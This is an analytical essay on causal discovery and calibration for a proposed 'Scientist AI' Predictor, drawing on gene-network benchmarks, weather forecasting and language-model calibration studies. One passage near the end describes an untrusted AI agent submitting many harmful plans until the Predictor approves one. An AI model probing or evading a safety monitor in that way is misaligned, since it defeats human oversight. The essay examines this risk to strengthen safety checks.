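A specialist who writes a prior over causal graphs has already chosen the variables. Methods that learn causal structure start from a list of variables and need repeated measurements of each one, plus experiments or extra assumptions to determine which variables cause which. A general system would have no such list, and many of its statements would describe things that nobody has ever measured.

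### Which way an arrow points

In a large hypothetical sample of cells, protein A is high in 40%. Protein B is high in 90% of the cells with high A and in 30% of the rest. An arrow from A to B would explain these figures. An arrow from B to A would explain them equally well, with B high in 54% of all cells, and A high in 67% of the cells with high B and in 9% of the rest. Both proteins are high in 36% of cells, only A in 4%, only B in 18% and neither in 42%. Both graphs can match these shares exactly, so measuring more cells will never show which one is right.

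An experiment can. The biologist forces A high in twenty new cells. If A causes B, about 90% of them should have high B. If B causes A, forcing A up does nothing to B, and the figure stays at 54%. If 18 of the twenty cells have high B, that result is about 465 times as probable under the arrow from A to B. Causal notation marks an intervention with the word "do". If B causes A, then:

P(B high | A high) = 0.90, but P(B high | do(A high)) = 0.54

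With three variables, observation alone is sometimes enough to determine the direction of causation. If A and B each vary with C but not with each other, the arrows should run from A and B into C, because a chain through C or a shared cause at C would make A and B vary together. This assumes that effects don't cancel exactly. If A raised B directly but lowered it by the same amount through C, A and B would appear unrelated. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, describes stronger assumptions that single out one graph, such as linear effects with equally large random noise in every variable.

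The number of possible causal graphs grows very quickly with the number of variables. There are 25 graphs for three variables, 29,281 for five, about 3 × 10²² for eleven and about 10⁷² for twenty. Even unlimited observations could not distinguish between graphs that predict the same independencies, and the 29,281 five-variable graphs fall into 8,782 such groups. A Bayesian method can keep every graph in a group and divide the group's probability among them according to the prior. Deleu argues that picking one graph arbitrarily could lead to unsafe decisions, because graphs in the same group can predict completely different effects from an intervention.

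Deleu illustrates interventions with a barometer. Its readings vary with the weather, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the needle doesn't cause the weather. Deleu concludes from this that the weather causes the reading, but that follows only if they are the only two variables. This list of variables leaves out air pressure, which drives both, and moving the needle could not have revealed it.

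### Networks of genes

The eleven-protein data suggest that experiments help. The exact posterior from the larger dataset, which included many experiments, ranked the known arrows far better than any method did with only measurements of undisturbed cells. Some of that gain must come from having six times as much data.

Biologists can now run such experiments on hundreds of genes, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down a chosen gene in each cell and then measuring how active the cell's other genes are. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) compared leading methods on data of this kind. Methods that used the experimental data did no better than methods that used only data from undisturbed cells, although experimental data had helped in tests on simulated data. Many methods also scaled poorly to networks of this size.

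Sprengel and Velten found a similar gap in their November 2026 benchmark, *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*. They tested six methods, five of them on simulated networks, and scored each inferred network from 0 to 1, rewarding finding real arrows and, more heavily, avoiding false ones. On simulated networks of ten genes, AVICI, a neural network that its developers had trained in advance on simulated causal models, scored highest at 0.92. DCDI, which fits a graph to each dataset separately, scored 0.90. Comparing each gene's average activity with and without the intervention scored 0.80, and a popular method that ignores the experiments scored 0.53.

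These results depended on good conditions. AVICI and DCDI needed thousands of simulated cells to be competitive, and DCDI couldn't finish within 48 hours on networks of more than 50 genes. On real melanoma cells, with an average of 160 cells for each gene that the experimenters had turned down, Sprengel and Velten call the performance unreliable, which they attribute to noise and the difficulty of scaling up. Several assumptions also fail in real cells. DCDI, for example, can't represent feedback loops, which real gene networks can contain, and the framework assumes that the list of variables includes every shared cause. No complete map of the real network exists, so Sprengel and Velten judged the results indirectly, from the measured effects of the experiments and from databases of known gene regulation.

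*PSGRN* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive figures on the CausalBench data. The method starts by provisionally labelling strongly correlated pairs of genes as linked. It then trains a classifier on each pair's average activity before and after the experiments, and uses the classifier to correct those labels. One dataset covers 622 genes in a leukaemia cell line, which gives about 386,000 ordered pairs. Among the 1,000 pairs that PSGRN ranked highest, turning down the first gene measurably changed the second in 99.5% of cases. When the training data included no experiments, the figure was 69.5%.

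The 99.5% score mainly shows that measured effects recur in new cells. Song and colleagues trained on 80% of the cells and tested on the rest, so the training data already included cells with the same genes turned down as in the test cells. The simple comparison of averages scored slightly higher on this dataset. An effect that passes through a third gene also counts as a success, so the score doesn't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones.

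In a harder test, Song and colleagues hid all the cells for some of the interventions during training. The effects that PSGRN picked out were on average more than twice as large as those picked out by GRNBoost, an older method. This is better evidence that PSGRN learned something general about the genes.

They also compared PSGRN's top 5,000 pairs with databases of known interactions. About 67% of the pairs were in the databases, but they made up only 6.4% of the known interactions. Coverage was low mostly because the list was short. Even 5,000 correct pairs would have covered only about 10%. In a second cell line, 27% of the top pairs were in the databases. Much of this reference data records only that two proteins bind or work together, so a match is weak evidence for the direction of causation.

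A broader model can help fill in missing experiments. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) describes a model that predicts the effect of turning down a gene that nobody has tested. With these predictions added to the real data, leading methods from the CausalBench challenge missed significantly fewer real effects. This is encouraging for a general system, which would have to predict the results of many experiments that nobody has run. However, the model worked with genes that already had names and measurements.

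### Doing without arrows

If learning a causal graph is this hard, perhaps a general system should not try. In *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue that ordinary probability can answer any causal question without special causal notation. Their method is to write one probability model that covers both the observed world and the world after the intervention.

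Their example is a survey about aspirin. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, and their headaches also last longer. With the settings in one of their simulations, people who take twice the dose have headaches about 55% longer on average. Yet giving someone twice the dose would halve the expected length of the headache. The two answers average over headache severity in different ways:

Survey: Σ P(duration | severity, dose) × P(severity | dose)

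Intervention: Σ P(duration | severity, dose) × P(severity)

In the survey, a high dose is a sign of a severe headache. In the imagined experiment, someone else sets the dose, so severity has its usual distribution whatever the dose. Mlodozeniec and colleagues get the right answer by assuming that aspirin acts on the body the same way in both cases.

This approach suits the Scientist AI quite well because the Predictor could assign a probability to "B would rise if the laboratory raised A", as it would to any other statement, without constructing a causal graph. Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard much of the dispute with the causal school as terminological, and I see no mathematical reason to disagree.

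Dropping the notation doesn't remove the need for causal knowledge. Someone still had to know that severity matters and that the survey should record it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that causal questions need strong assumptions, and warn that if a modeller derives the imagined world from a graph by a fixed rule, graphs that fit the observations equally well can give different answers. A researcher writes causal knowledge into a narrow model, but a general system would have to learn it, mostly from records of experiments and from what people say about causes.

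### Kilograms and pounds

The 2026 Scientist AI design uses causal models. Each model is a program that takes any statement-variable and returns its direct causes and the rule that determines its value from them. Bengio and colleagues point out that this formalism gives no way to decide the direction of the causal arrow between a mass in kilograms and the same mass in pounds.

A person who weighs 80 kilograms, or 176 pounds, might ask what they would weigh in kilograms if they got down to 150 pounds. The right answer is 68. If the arrow in a causal model runs from kilograms to pounds, setting pounds to 150 leaves kilograms at 80. An arrow from pounds to kilograms gives 68, but it gives the wrong answer to the reverse question, because setting kilograms to 68 leaves pounds at 176. Experiments can't show which arrow is correct, because nobody can change one number without changing the other.

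When two numbers both record a person's mass, the sensible model has one variable for the mass and treats the numbers as two ways of writing it. Bengio and colleagues expect to eventually need a formalism that handles such constraints better, but they leave it for later. The problem hardly matters in a table of measurements, because a specialist would notice the duplicate column and delete it.

Overlaps are common in ordinary language, and many are only partial. For example, "the country is in recession", "output has fallen for two quarters" and "firms are laying people off" are closely related. The first two mean the same thing by one common definition, while falling output is a cause of layoffs. A system that treated the definition as a cause would predict that a government could end a recession by changing how it defines one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' approach helps because it makes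 the modeller specify what the intervention changes, but a general system would have to work that out from the user's wording.

One advantage of sentences over columns is that they can include times. A feedback loop between two genes breaks the rule against loops, but "A was high at noon", "B was high at one o'clock" and "A was high at two o'clock" form an ordinary chain. The 2026 design requires causes to come no later than their effects, so it can represent feedback this way. Gene-activity data usually can't provide these times because the standard measurement destroys the cell.

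### What replaces repeated measurements

Deleu and colleagues state that DAG-GFlowNet assumes independent samples that each record every variable. A general dataset would be more like a table with nearly every cell blank. If there were a million statements and each record gave the truth values of ten chosen at random, a pair of statements would appear together an average of 0.09 times in a billion records. Real records are much better because they group related statements, but many statements, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", can turn out true or false only once.

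The design gets repeated observations by requiring every future variable to share its mechanism with some past variable. Rain on that day in 2030 would follow the same rule as rain on earlier days, so decades of weather records become repeated measurements of one mechanism. Without something like this requirement, no amount of past data would help predict the future. The difficulty is knowing which past events share the mechanism.

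Causal structure is hard to learn when it depends on context, as it does in cell signalling. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling*, an older study, tested protein signalling across combinations of biological context, inhibiting drug and time. It found that the causal network depended on the context, and independent experiments supported this result. A causal link established in one kind of cell may therefore be missing in another.

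One can still assume that the mechanism is the same everywhere by treating cell type as one of its inputs. But this weakens the assumption, because almost any two mechanisms can be combined into one by adding an input that selects between them. Past data then reveal the mechanism only for the settings that somebody has tried.

With enough similar cases, a system can still make a reasonable forecast for a new setting. If raising A raises B with probability 0.9 in thirty types of cell and 0.2 in ten others, a reasonable estimate for an untested type is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.73. This calculation assumes that the untested type is comparable to the other forty. For a new kind of treaty or currency, a person or program must first decide which older ones are comparable, and the assumption provides no rule for doing so.

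### Why people say what they say

Most of the data would be records of what people said, so the system would have to infer facts from claims. Bengio and colleagues assume that with enough data, the leading causal models will usually explain claims by facts about the world. They argue that beliefs are generally caused by the way things are, and that a single fact can explain claims in many places.

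Positing a shared cause can greatly shorten the description of the data. Suppose fifty laboratories report on whether a compound is toxic, and 45 say that it is. Describing the reports as separate fair coin tosses takes 50 bits. If the reports instead reflect one underlying fact that each laboratory gets right 90% of the time, describing them takes about 24 bits, including one for the fact itself.

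However, "toxicologists believe the compound is toxic" would save just as many bits, so choosing between the two again depends on direct evidence, such as what happens to mice that eat the compound. Bengio and colleagues add that facts constrain one another, whereas records of what people claimed can all be true even when the claims contradict each other. This makes the assumption fairly safe in subjects with many measurements that constrain one another.

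The assumption that facts explain what people write is less safe where people mostly repeat other people. Thousands of websites can attribute a saying to a famous physicist who never said it, and the best explanation is that they copied it. Bengio and colleagues say only that facts will typically play a central role, so such cases don't refute them. But the system will get the attribution right only if it gives a few early documents more weight than thousands of copies.

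A related assumption is that language will determine the meaning of unobserved statements. The same words express both a fact and the content of a claim about it, so the simplest thing for a network to learn is one meaning for both. A different, unusual meaning would take extra bits to describe, which lowers its prior probability. It would also have to be consistent with the statement's paraphrases, translations and logical consequences, and with related measurements.

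This is a good argument against strange meanings, but it is less helpful with ordinary vagueness. When a biologist writes that A raises B, the sentence often means "in the cells we tested". A doctor who asks the system the same question probably means "in my patient". Bengio and colleagues require that the Predictor not confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data justify it, so it should answer the doctor with more uncertainty. They present these assumptions about facts and meaning as premises to test experimentally, and have not yet shown that a trained system satisfies them.

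### What a language model learns from names

Existing language models offer some evidence about what happens when causal knowledge comes mainly from text. In Zou and Liu's tests, a language model's useful information about effects came from the names of the features. The models tended to describe how a feature and an outcome vary together instead of the feature's separate effect, which is much like the error in the aspirin survey. Text contains many statements about which things occur together, and a model that repeats them will often give the wrong answer about an intervention.

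Other results from 2026 are more favourable. The proteins in ProteinWorld were invented, so the models can't have been repeating known relations, but the prompt stated the causal rules. The language model in Murphy's Model Discovery Agent had less help and proposed hidden causes that nobody had listed, though it relied on statistical software to test them.

Together, these results suggest that language models are good at proposing causes and at reasoning from causal rules they have been given. The results are weaker evidence that a language model can recover those rules from raw data on its own. To test this directly, researchers could give a model the same experimental data three times: once with the real gene names, once with neutral labels, and once with the names swapped. A model that only repeats known relations would do badly with neutral labels, and with swapped names it would report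 the relations already known for those names, whatever the data showed.

The names should still matter a little, because they are legitimate prior information. If swapped names give odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the wrong arrow, the experiment on twenty cells should shift the odds to about 52 to 1 in favour of the right one. A useful test would therefore measure how quickly the influence of the names fades as data accumulate.

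### Taking the list away

Besides tests that use paraphrases, translations and paired questions about facts and claims, Bengio and colleagues propose other ways to test their assumptions. Researchers could read samples from the Explainer to check whether it uses facts to explain claims. They could also test whether the Predictor handles contradictions and logical consequences correctly, and whether it works on kinds of statement that appeared mostly as claims in its training data.

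These tests would detect inconsistent answers more easily than consistent errors. A Predictor that interpreted "toxic" as "toxic according to toxicologists" could give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question, in every language. The paired questions would reveal this error only where toxicologists are mistaken and the data contain enough evidence to show that they are.

The gene experiments could test more directly whether a system can learn causal structure without a list of variables. Researchers would start with an ordinary table of measurements and a method that does well on it. They would then rewrite the measurements as sentences, use several names for each gene, delete most of the entries, and finally remove every mention of a gene that regulates many of the others. After each change, a general system would have to predict the effects of interventions that the researchers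 had held back.

If accuracy fell only when the data became sparse, the lack of a list would be manageable, and more records might solve the problem. A sharp fall after the renaming would mean that the system couldn't tell when two sentences describe the same thing. The last change matters most, because a general system will often be missing an important cause. Its predictions will probably get worse, as any method's would, but it should also become less confident. If it stayed just as confident, people relying on its answers couldn't tell that a cause was missing.

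## Whether calibration survives outside the domain where it was checked

Researchers can check a narrow model's calibration with simulations or frequent real outcomes. A general model would also answer questions in fields that have neither, so its users would have to assume that calibration measured in one subject holds in another.

### Matching the posterior and matching the world

A network can match the correct posterior for its model and still be badly calibrated about real events. The coin network described earlier answers 0.67 after seven heads in ten tosses. It passes any test that uses its own simulator, because 67% of the simulated coins with that record land heads on the next toss. Only about 52% of the real coins with that record do.

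Conversely, a system can be well calibrated without using its evidence well. A program that ignores the ten tosses and always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of all tosses land heads. But its answer is far from the posterior and gives the user no information about the coin in question.

### Checking a network against causes that researchers chose

Simulation-based calibration, introduced in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018), is the standard test of whether a network matches its posterior. A researcher draws a cause from the prior, such as an object's weight, simulates data from it, and gives the data to the network. The network returns several samples from its posterior, say nine guesses at the weight. The researcher counts how many of the nine are below the true weight, then repeats the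 procedure with a new weight.

If the posterior is right, the true weight and the nine guesses come from the same distribution, so the true weight is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among them. In 1,000 repetitions, each position should come up about 100 times. The posteriors are too narrow if the true weight falls below or above all nine guesses too often, and too wide if it falls in the middle too often. If it falls too often at only one end, the guesses are consistently too high or too low.

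The repetitions are essential because a correct 90% range misses the truth one time in ten, and a faulty program whose ranges are much too wide would pass almost any single test.

Suppose a network finds the right centre of a bell-shaped posterior but reports half the correct standard deviation. Its 90% ranges will contain the truth only about 59% of the time. The test would detect this easily, and the researcher could use the results to correct the ranges. The network's 99.9% range is as wide as a correct 90% range, so the researcher could relabel it as the 90% range. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) develops this idea of using the test to correct a posterior.

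Talts and colleagues write that the test checks only the computation and can't show whether the model is rich enough to capture the truth. The test also usually checks one quantity at a time. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that a posterior can pass the test for each quantity separately and still be wrong about how the quantities are related. For example, if two statements are always both true or both false, and each is true half the time, a system can correctly give each a probability of 0.5 but wrongly give "both are true" 0.25 instead of 0.5. This matters for the Scientist AI, whose queries can join statements with "and".

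### Overconfidence with a perfect simulator

Networks often fail this kind of test even when the simulator is exactly right. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested the leading methods on seven problems, including the spread of an infection, predator and prey populations, and the masses of colliding black holes. They measured expected coverage, which is how often a method's ranges contain the true cause across many simulated cases. A method's 90% ranges should contain it at least 90% of the time.

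Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence was usually worst when the methods had few simulations to learn from, but even about 131,000 simulations, the most tested, didn't reliably remove it. The theorem that the exact posterior gives the lowest training loss still holds in these cases, but the networks hadn't reached that posterior. Their errors tended toward overconfidence, which is more dangerous than underconfidence.

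*Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) warns that an artificially narrow posterior can exclude the true values, leading researchers to reject a correct theory or mistake an instrument's errors for new physics. Hermans and colleagues argue that a method should therefore err on the side of posteriors that are too wide.

Averaging five separately trained networks produced ranges with consistently higher coverage than those of a typical single network, although they were sometimes still too narrow. The same method would be easy to apply to a general model, except that the model would have to be trained five times.

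Calibration is easier to check with amortized inference, because a trained network can be tested on thousands of new simulated cases without retraining. Methods that start afresh for each dataset have to repeat their whole calculation for each test case. In Hermans and colleagues' experiments, evaluating one of those methods on 300 test cases took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with 200 days for an amortized method on at least 5,000 cases. A trained Predictor would be just as easy to test, but only on questions with known answers.

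All of this assumes a correct simulator. Kelly and Frazier point out that when the model is wrong, even exact Bayesian ranges generally contain the truth less often than their stated probability. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* compared ways of allowing for such errors. A method that assumed one fixed kind of error was well calibrated only when the real error was of that kind. A method that learned the error from data stayed close to calibrated on all four test problems. So calibration can survive a wrong model if there are enough real observations to learn how the model is wrong.

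### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have unusually many real observations to check their predictions against. They express uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions or random variations. If 40 of 50 forecasts predict rain, the forecast probability of rain is 0.8. Forecasters check an ensemble much as Talts and colleagues check a posterior, by counting how often the actual temperature or wind speed falls at each rank among the predictions. They also divide the ensemble's spread by the typical error of its average. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident.

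Many of the newest systems train on a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. If it really rains on a fraction p of such days and the forecast is q, the average squared penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, so the expected penalty is lowest when q = p. If the real chance of rain is 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.21 for answering 0.3 and 0.25 for answering 0.1. For quantities such as wind speed, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the same penalty over every possible threshold.

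Google DeepMind trained its FGN model on this score. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) tested FGN on the weather of 2023 and found that its ratio of spread to error was close to 1 throughout its 15-day forecasts. The training score seems to matter. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compared a model trained on the score with one trained by diffusion, a method that learns to remove noise from data. The diffusion model was overconfident for many quantities, while the model trained on the score was much closer to calibrated.

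FGN's results come from a global grid of estimated weather conditions, the same kind of data it trained on. Individual weather stations are a harder test. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, examined wind forecasts for 9,246 stations in the autumn of 2025. The forecasts came from two systems at the European weather centre ECMWF, a physics-based system and an AI system that, like FGN, was trained on the score. Both were strongly overconfident and scored worse than a forecast made only from each station's 50 most recent wind measurements. This is probably partly because each forecast describes the nearest point on a coarse grid, while the station may stand in a sheltered valley or on an exposed hill.

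Kocsis and Baran then corrected the forecasts using the errors of the previous 60 days. This removed much but not all of the overconfidence, and the corrected forecasts beat the simple one up to 11 days ahead. ECMWF has since upgraded both systems, so the current versions may do better.

Newer models have similar gaps. *Vernier* (November 2026) describes a model that makes detailed local forecasts with 64 ensemble members. The measured wind was below all 64 in 11.6% of cases, compared with about 1.5% for a calibrated ensemble. The model would therefore give a poor estimate of the chance of a nearly calm hour.

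A model can be overconfident about some quantities and underconfident about others. ECMWF lists too much spread as a known issue for a range of variables, including air temperature about a kilometre and a half above the ground, while Kocsis and Baran found too little spread in the AI system's wind forecasts at stations. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026), the ratio was 1.03 one day ahead and 0.93 ten days ahead, but only 0.60 for the model's estimate of the weather at the start of the forecast. These differences all occur within weather forecasting, and forecasters know about them only because they have so many measurements to check forecasts against.

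### How a good average can mislead

The problem is worse for a system that covers many subjects. Suppose a general model gives every answer an 80% probability of being right. Its chemistry answers are right 95% of the time and its political answers 65% of the time. If a test contains equal numbers of each, 80% of the answers are right, and the model looks perfectly calibrated. Someone who uses it only for politics will get wrong answers 35% of the time while expecting them 20% of the time.

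The result also depends on what users ask about. If nine-tenths of the questions were about politics, only 68% of the answers would be right. The model could pass its tests and then become overconfident in use only because its users asked about different topics than the testers did.

No single correction can fix this, because lowering every answer would help with politics and make chemistry worse. *Xaurora* (2026) describes the same difficulty in weather forecasting, where a ratio of 1 for the whole globe doesn't guarantee the right spread in any particular place. Its remedy is to sort places by forecast uncertainty and check each group separately. Multiplying every spread by the same number can't fix a model that is too confident in one group and too cautious in another.

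For a general model, the natural groups are subjects. Answering with the model's true accuracy in each subject, 0.95 in chemistry and 0.65 in politics, instead of 0.8 everywhere lowers the average squared penalty from 0.16 to about 0.14. But checking each subject separately requires enough resolved questions in each one. With 100 resolved politics questions, the measured accuracy would typically be within about 5 percentage points of the true 65%, which is enough to show that 0.8 is too high. With ten, it would typically be off by about 15 points, which is as large as the gap between 0.8 and 0.65.

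Calibration is harder to check within finer groups of questions. Politics includes both elections, which are frequent and come with polls, and coups, which are rare and come with little warning. A model could be calibrated for politics as a whole only because its excess caution about elections offsets its overconfidence about coups. At some point the groups become too small to check, and a question about an unprecedented event is the only one in its group.

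### Calibration in language models

Zou and Liu's tests showed how much a language model's calibration can vary between datasets. Training after the first stage can also make calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a clear but old example. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between the original model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points. After further training, including reinforcement learning, to make the model more useful, the gap was 7.4 points.

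One likely reason is that the usual rewards don't depend on stated confidence. If a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer, and admitting doubt earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this by having the model state a probability q with each answer and subtracting the squared penalty from the reward:

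reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right scores an average of 0.36 if it states a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 if it states 1. Its average score also rises when its answers are more likely to be right, so it can report its confidence accurately without giving up correct answers.

On the kind of question used in training, which requires combining facts from several documents, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was about the same. On other kinds of question, the model trained with the new reward was still better calibrated than the one trained the ordinary way, but noticeably less so than on familiar questions. This is encouraging for transfer because the model evidently learned something general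 about judging its own answers. It also suggests that calibration measured on the training subjects will overstate calibration elsewhere.

Forecasting is a better test of a general model because nobody knows the answers in advance. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, continually adds questions from prediction markets and regularly updated datasets. In October 2025 the institute reported that forecasts from GPT-4.5, the best model it had tested, had an average squared error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for expert human forecasters. Models have improved a lot since then and may well have closed the gap.

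A forecasting score depends on knowledge as well as calibration, so a good score doesn't guarantee good calibration. Suppose 30% of the events in a set of questions happen. A forecaster who always answers 0.3 is perfectly calibrated and has an average squared error of 0.21. Another forecaster, who can tell that half the events have a 10% chance and the rest a 50% chance, is equally well calibrated but has an error of 0.17. A model could therefore improve its score by learning more about the world without becoming better calibrated.

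Forecasting benchmarks also favour subjects that produce clear outcomes within weeks or months. Transfer is least necessary in those subjects, because researchers can check a general model's calibration on them directly.

### Epistemic caution

For the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues ask for something weaker than full calibration. Their main concern is confident answers that the posterior doesn't support, and they call the absence of such answers epistemic caution. At a chosen level ρ, the Predictor Q fails on a question if:

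Q > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while Pₙ > ρ

At level 0.1, an answer above 0.95 is a failure if the posterior is below 0.9, and an answer below 0.05 is a failure if the posterior is above 0.1. Suppose the posterior probability that a new solvent is safe to heat is 0.85. An answer of 0.96 would be a failure but an answer of 0.94 would not, even though it is almost as misleading.

Checking only one level can miss large errors. If the posterior were 0.5, an answer of 0.94 would still pass at level 0.1. Bengio and colleagues therefore require failures to become rare at every level between 0 and 1. This error would count at level 0.4, where an answer above 0.8 fails if the posterior is below 0.6.

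Excessive doubt never counts as a failure of caution, so a Predictor that answered 0.5 to everything would be perfectly cautious at every level but useless. Bengio and colleagues therefore also require an accurate Predictor to approach the posterior. Penalizing overconfidence but not excessive doubt makes sense for a system meant to block dangerous actions, because an unnecessary refusal usually does less harm than a disaster. Hermans and colleagues similarly prefer ranges that are too wide to ranges that are too narrow.

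At level 0.1, every failure involves a gap of more than 0.05 between the Predictor and the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the share of deployment questions with a gap larger than any fixed amount shrinks to zero, so the share of failures must shrink to zero as well. The logic is sound, but assuming that the network becomes accurate on the questions people actually ask means assuming most of what a sceptic would want to see demonstrated.

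The result also concerns the share of questions on which a system fails. A system that fails on one question in 100,000 and answers a million a day will give ten unjustifiably confident answers daily. Bengio and colleagues compare such questions to cases where a well-established scientific theory fails when an experiment tests it under new conditions. People would also most want to know that the system is unsure in those cases.

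Someone who searches for the failures will find more of them than an ordinary user will. Suppose the Predictor checks plans from an untrusted AI agent and wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The assumption about deployment questions would have to cover the questions such an agent produces, but Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial queries outside the paper's scope.

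Even complete success would guarantee only that the Predictor agrees with the posterior. If the data and the prior give a posterior probability of 0.97 that the solvent is safe, a Predictor that answers 0.97 meets the definition of cautious even if the solvent explodes. Simulation-based calibration has the same limit because it draws its test worlds from the prior. A posterior is calibrated on average over those worlds, but the one real world may not be a typical draw.

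### Checks that need no simulator

Consistency tests, such as checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one, require neither a simulator nor known outcomes. They are easy to run and work in every subject, and a failure proves that at least one answer is wrong. But passing them is weak evidence of calibration. A model that assigns a probability of 0.8 to a coup and 0.2 to no coup is consistent even if such coups happen only 10% of the time. The best current models are already quite consistent by Potash's measure, so these tests may soon find few faults in them.

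Artificial worlds such as ProteinWorld test whether a system can calculate a posterior when the rules are known. Researchers can make as many of these worlds as they like and cover many kinds of reasoning, but such tests can't show whether the system's assumptions about the real world are right.

Only real outcomes can directly test whether a general model's calibration holds outside the domain where it was checked. Besides new forecasts, researchers could use experiments, court decisions or archaeological finds that postdate the training data. They would need to publish the results separately for each subject, with the number of questions. Some claims may never get a confirmed answer, such as what a dead politician intended. For these, researchers could test only related claims that do get one, such as what the politician's unopened letters say. They would still have to judge whether calibration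 on the letters is good evidence of calibration on the intentions.

Researchers could measure how well calibration transfers by taking twenty subjects with plenty of recorded outcomes, training a model and correcting its probabilities on nineteen, and testing it on the twentieth. They would repeat this until every subject had been left out once. Some of the twenty should differ greatly from the rest, because doing well on biochemistry after training on chemistry and biology would prove little. If the model were about as well calibrated on the left-out subjects as on new questions from the familiar ones, people would have some reason to trust its probabilities where nobody can check them. If it were much worse, designers could at least use the size of the gap to decide how much wider to make the safety margins in an unfamiliar subject.
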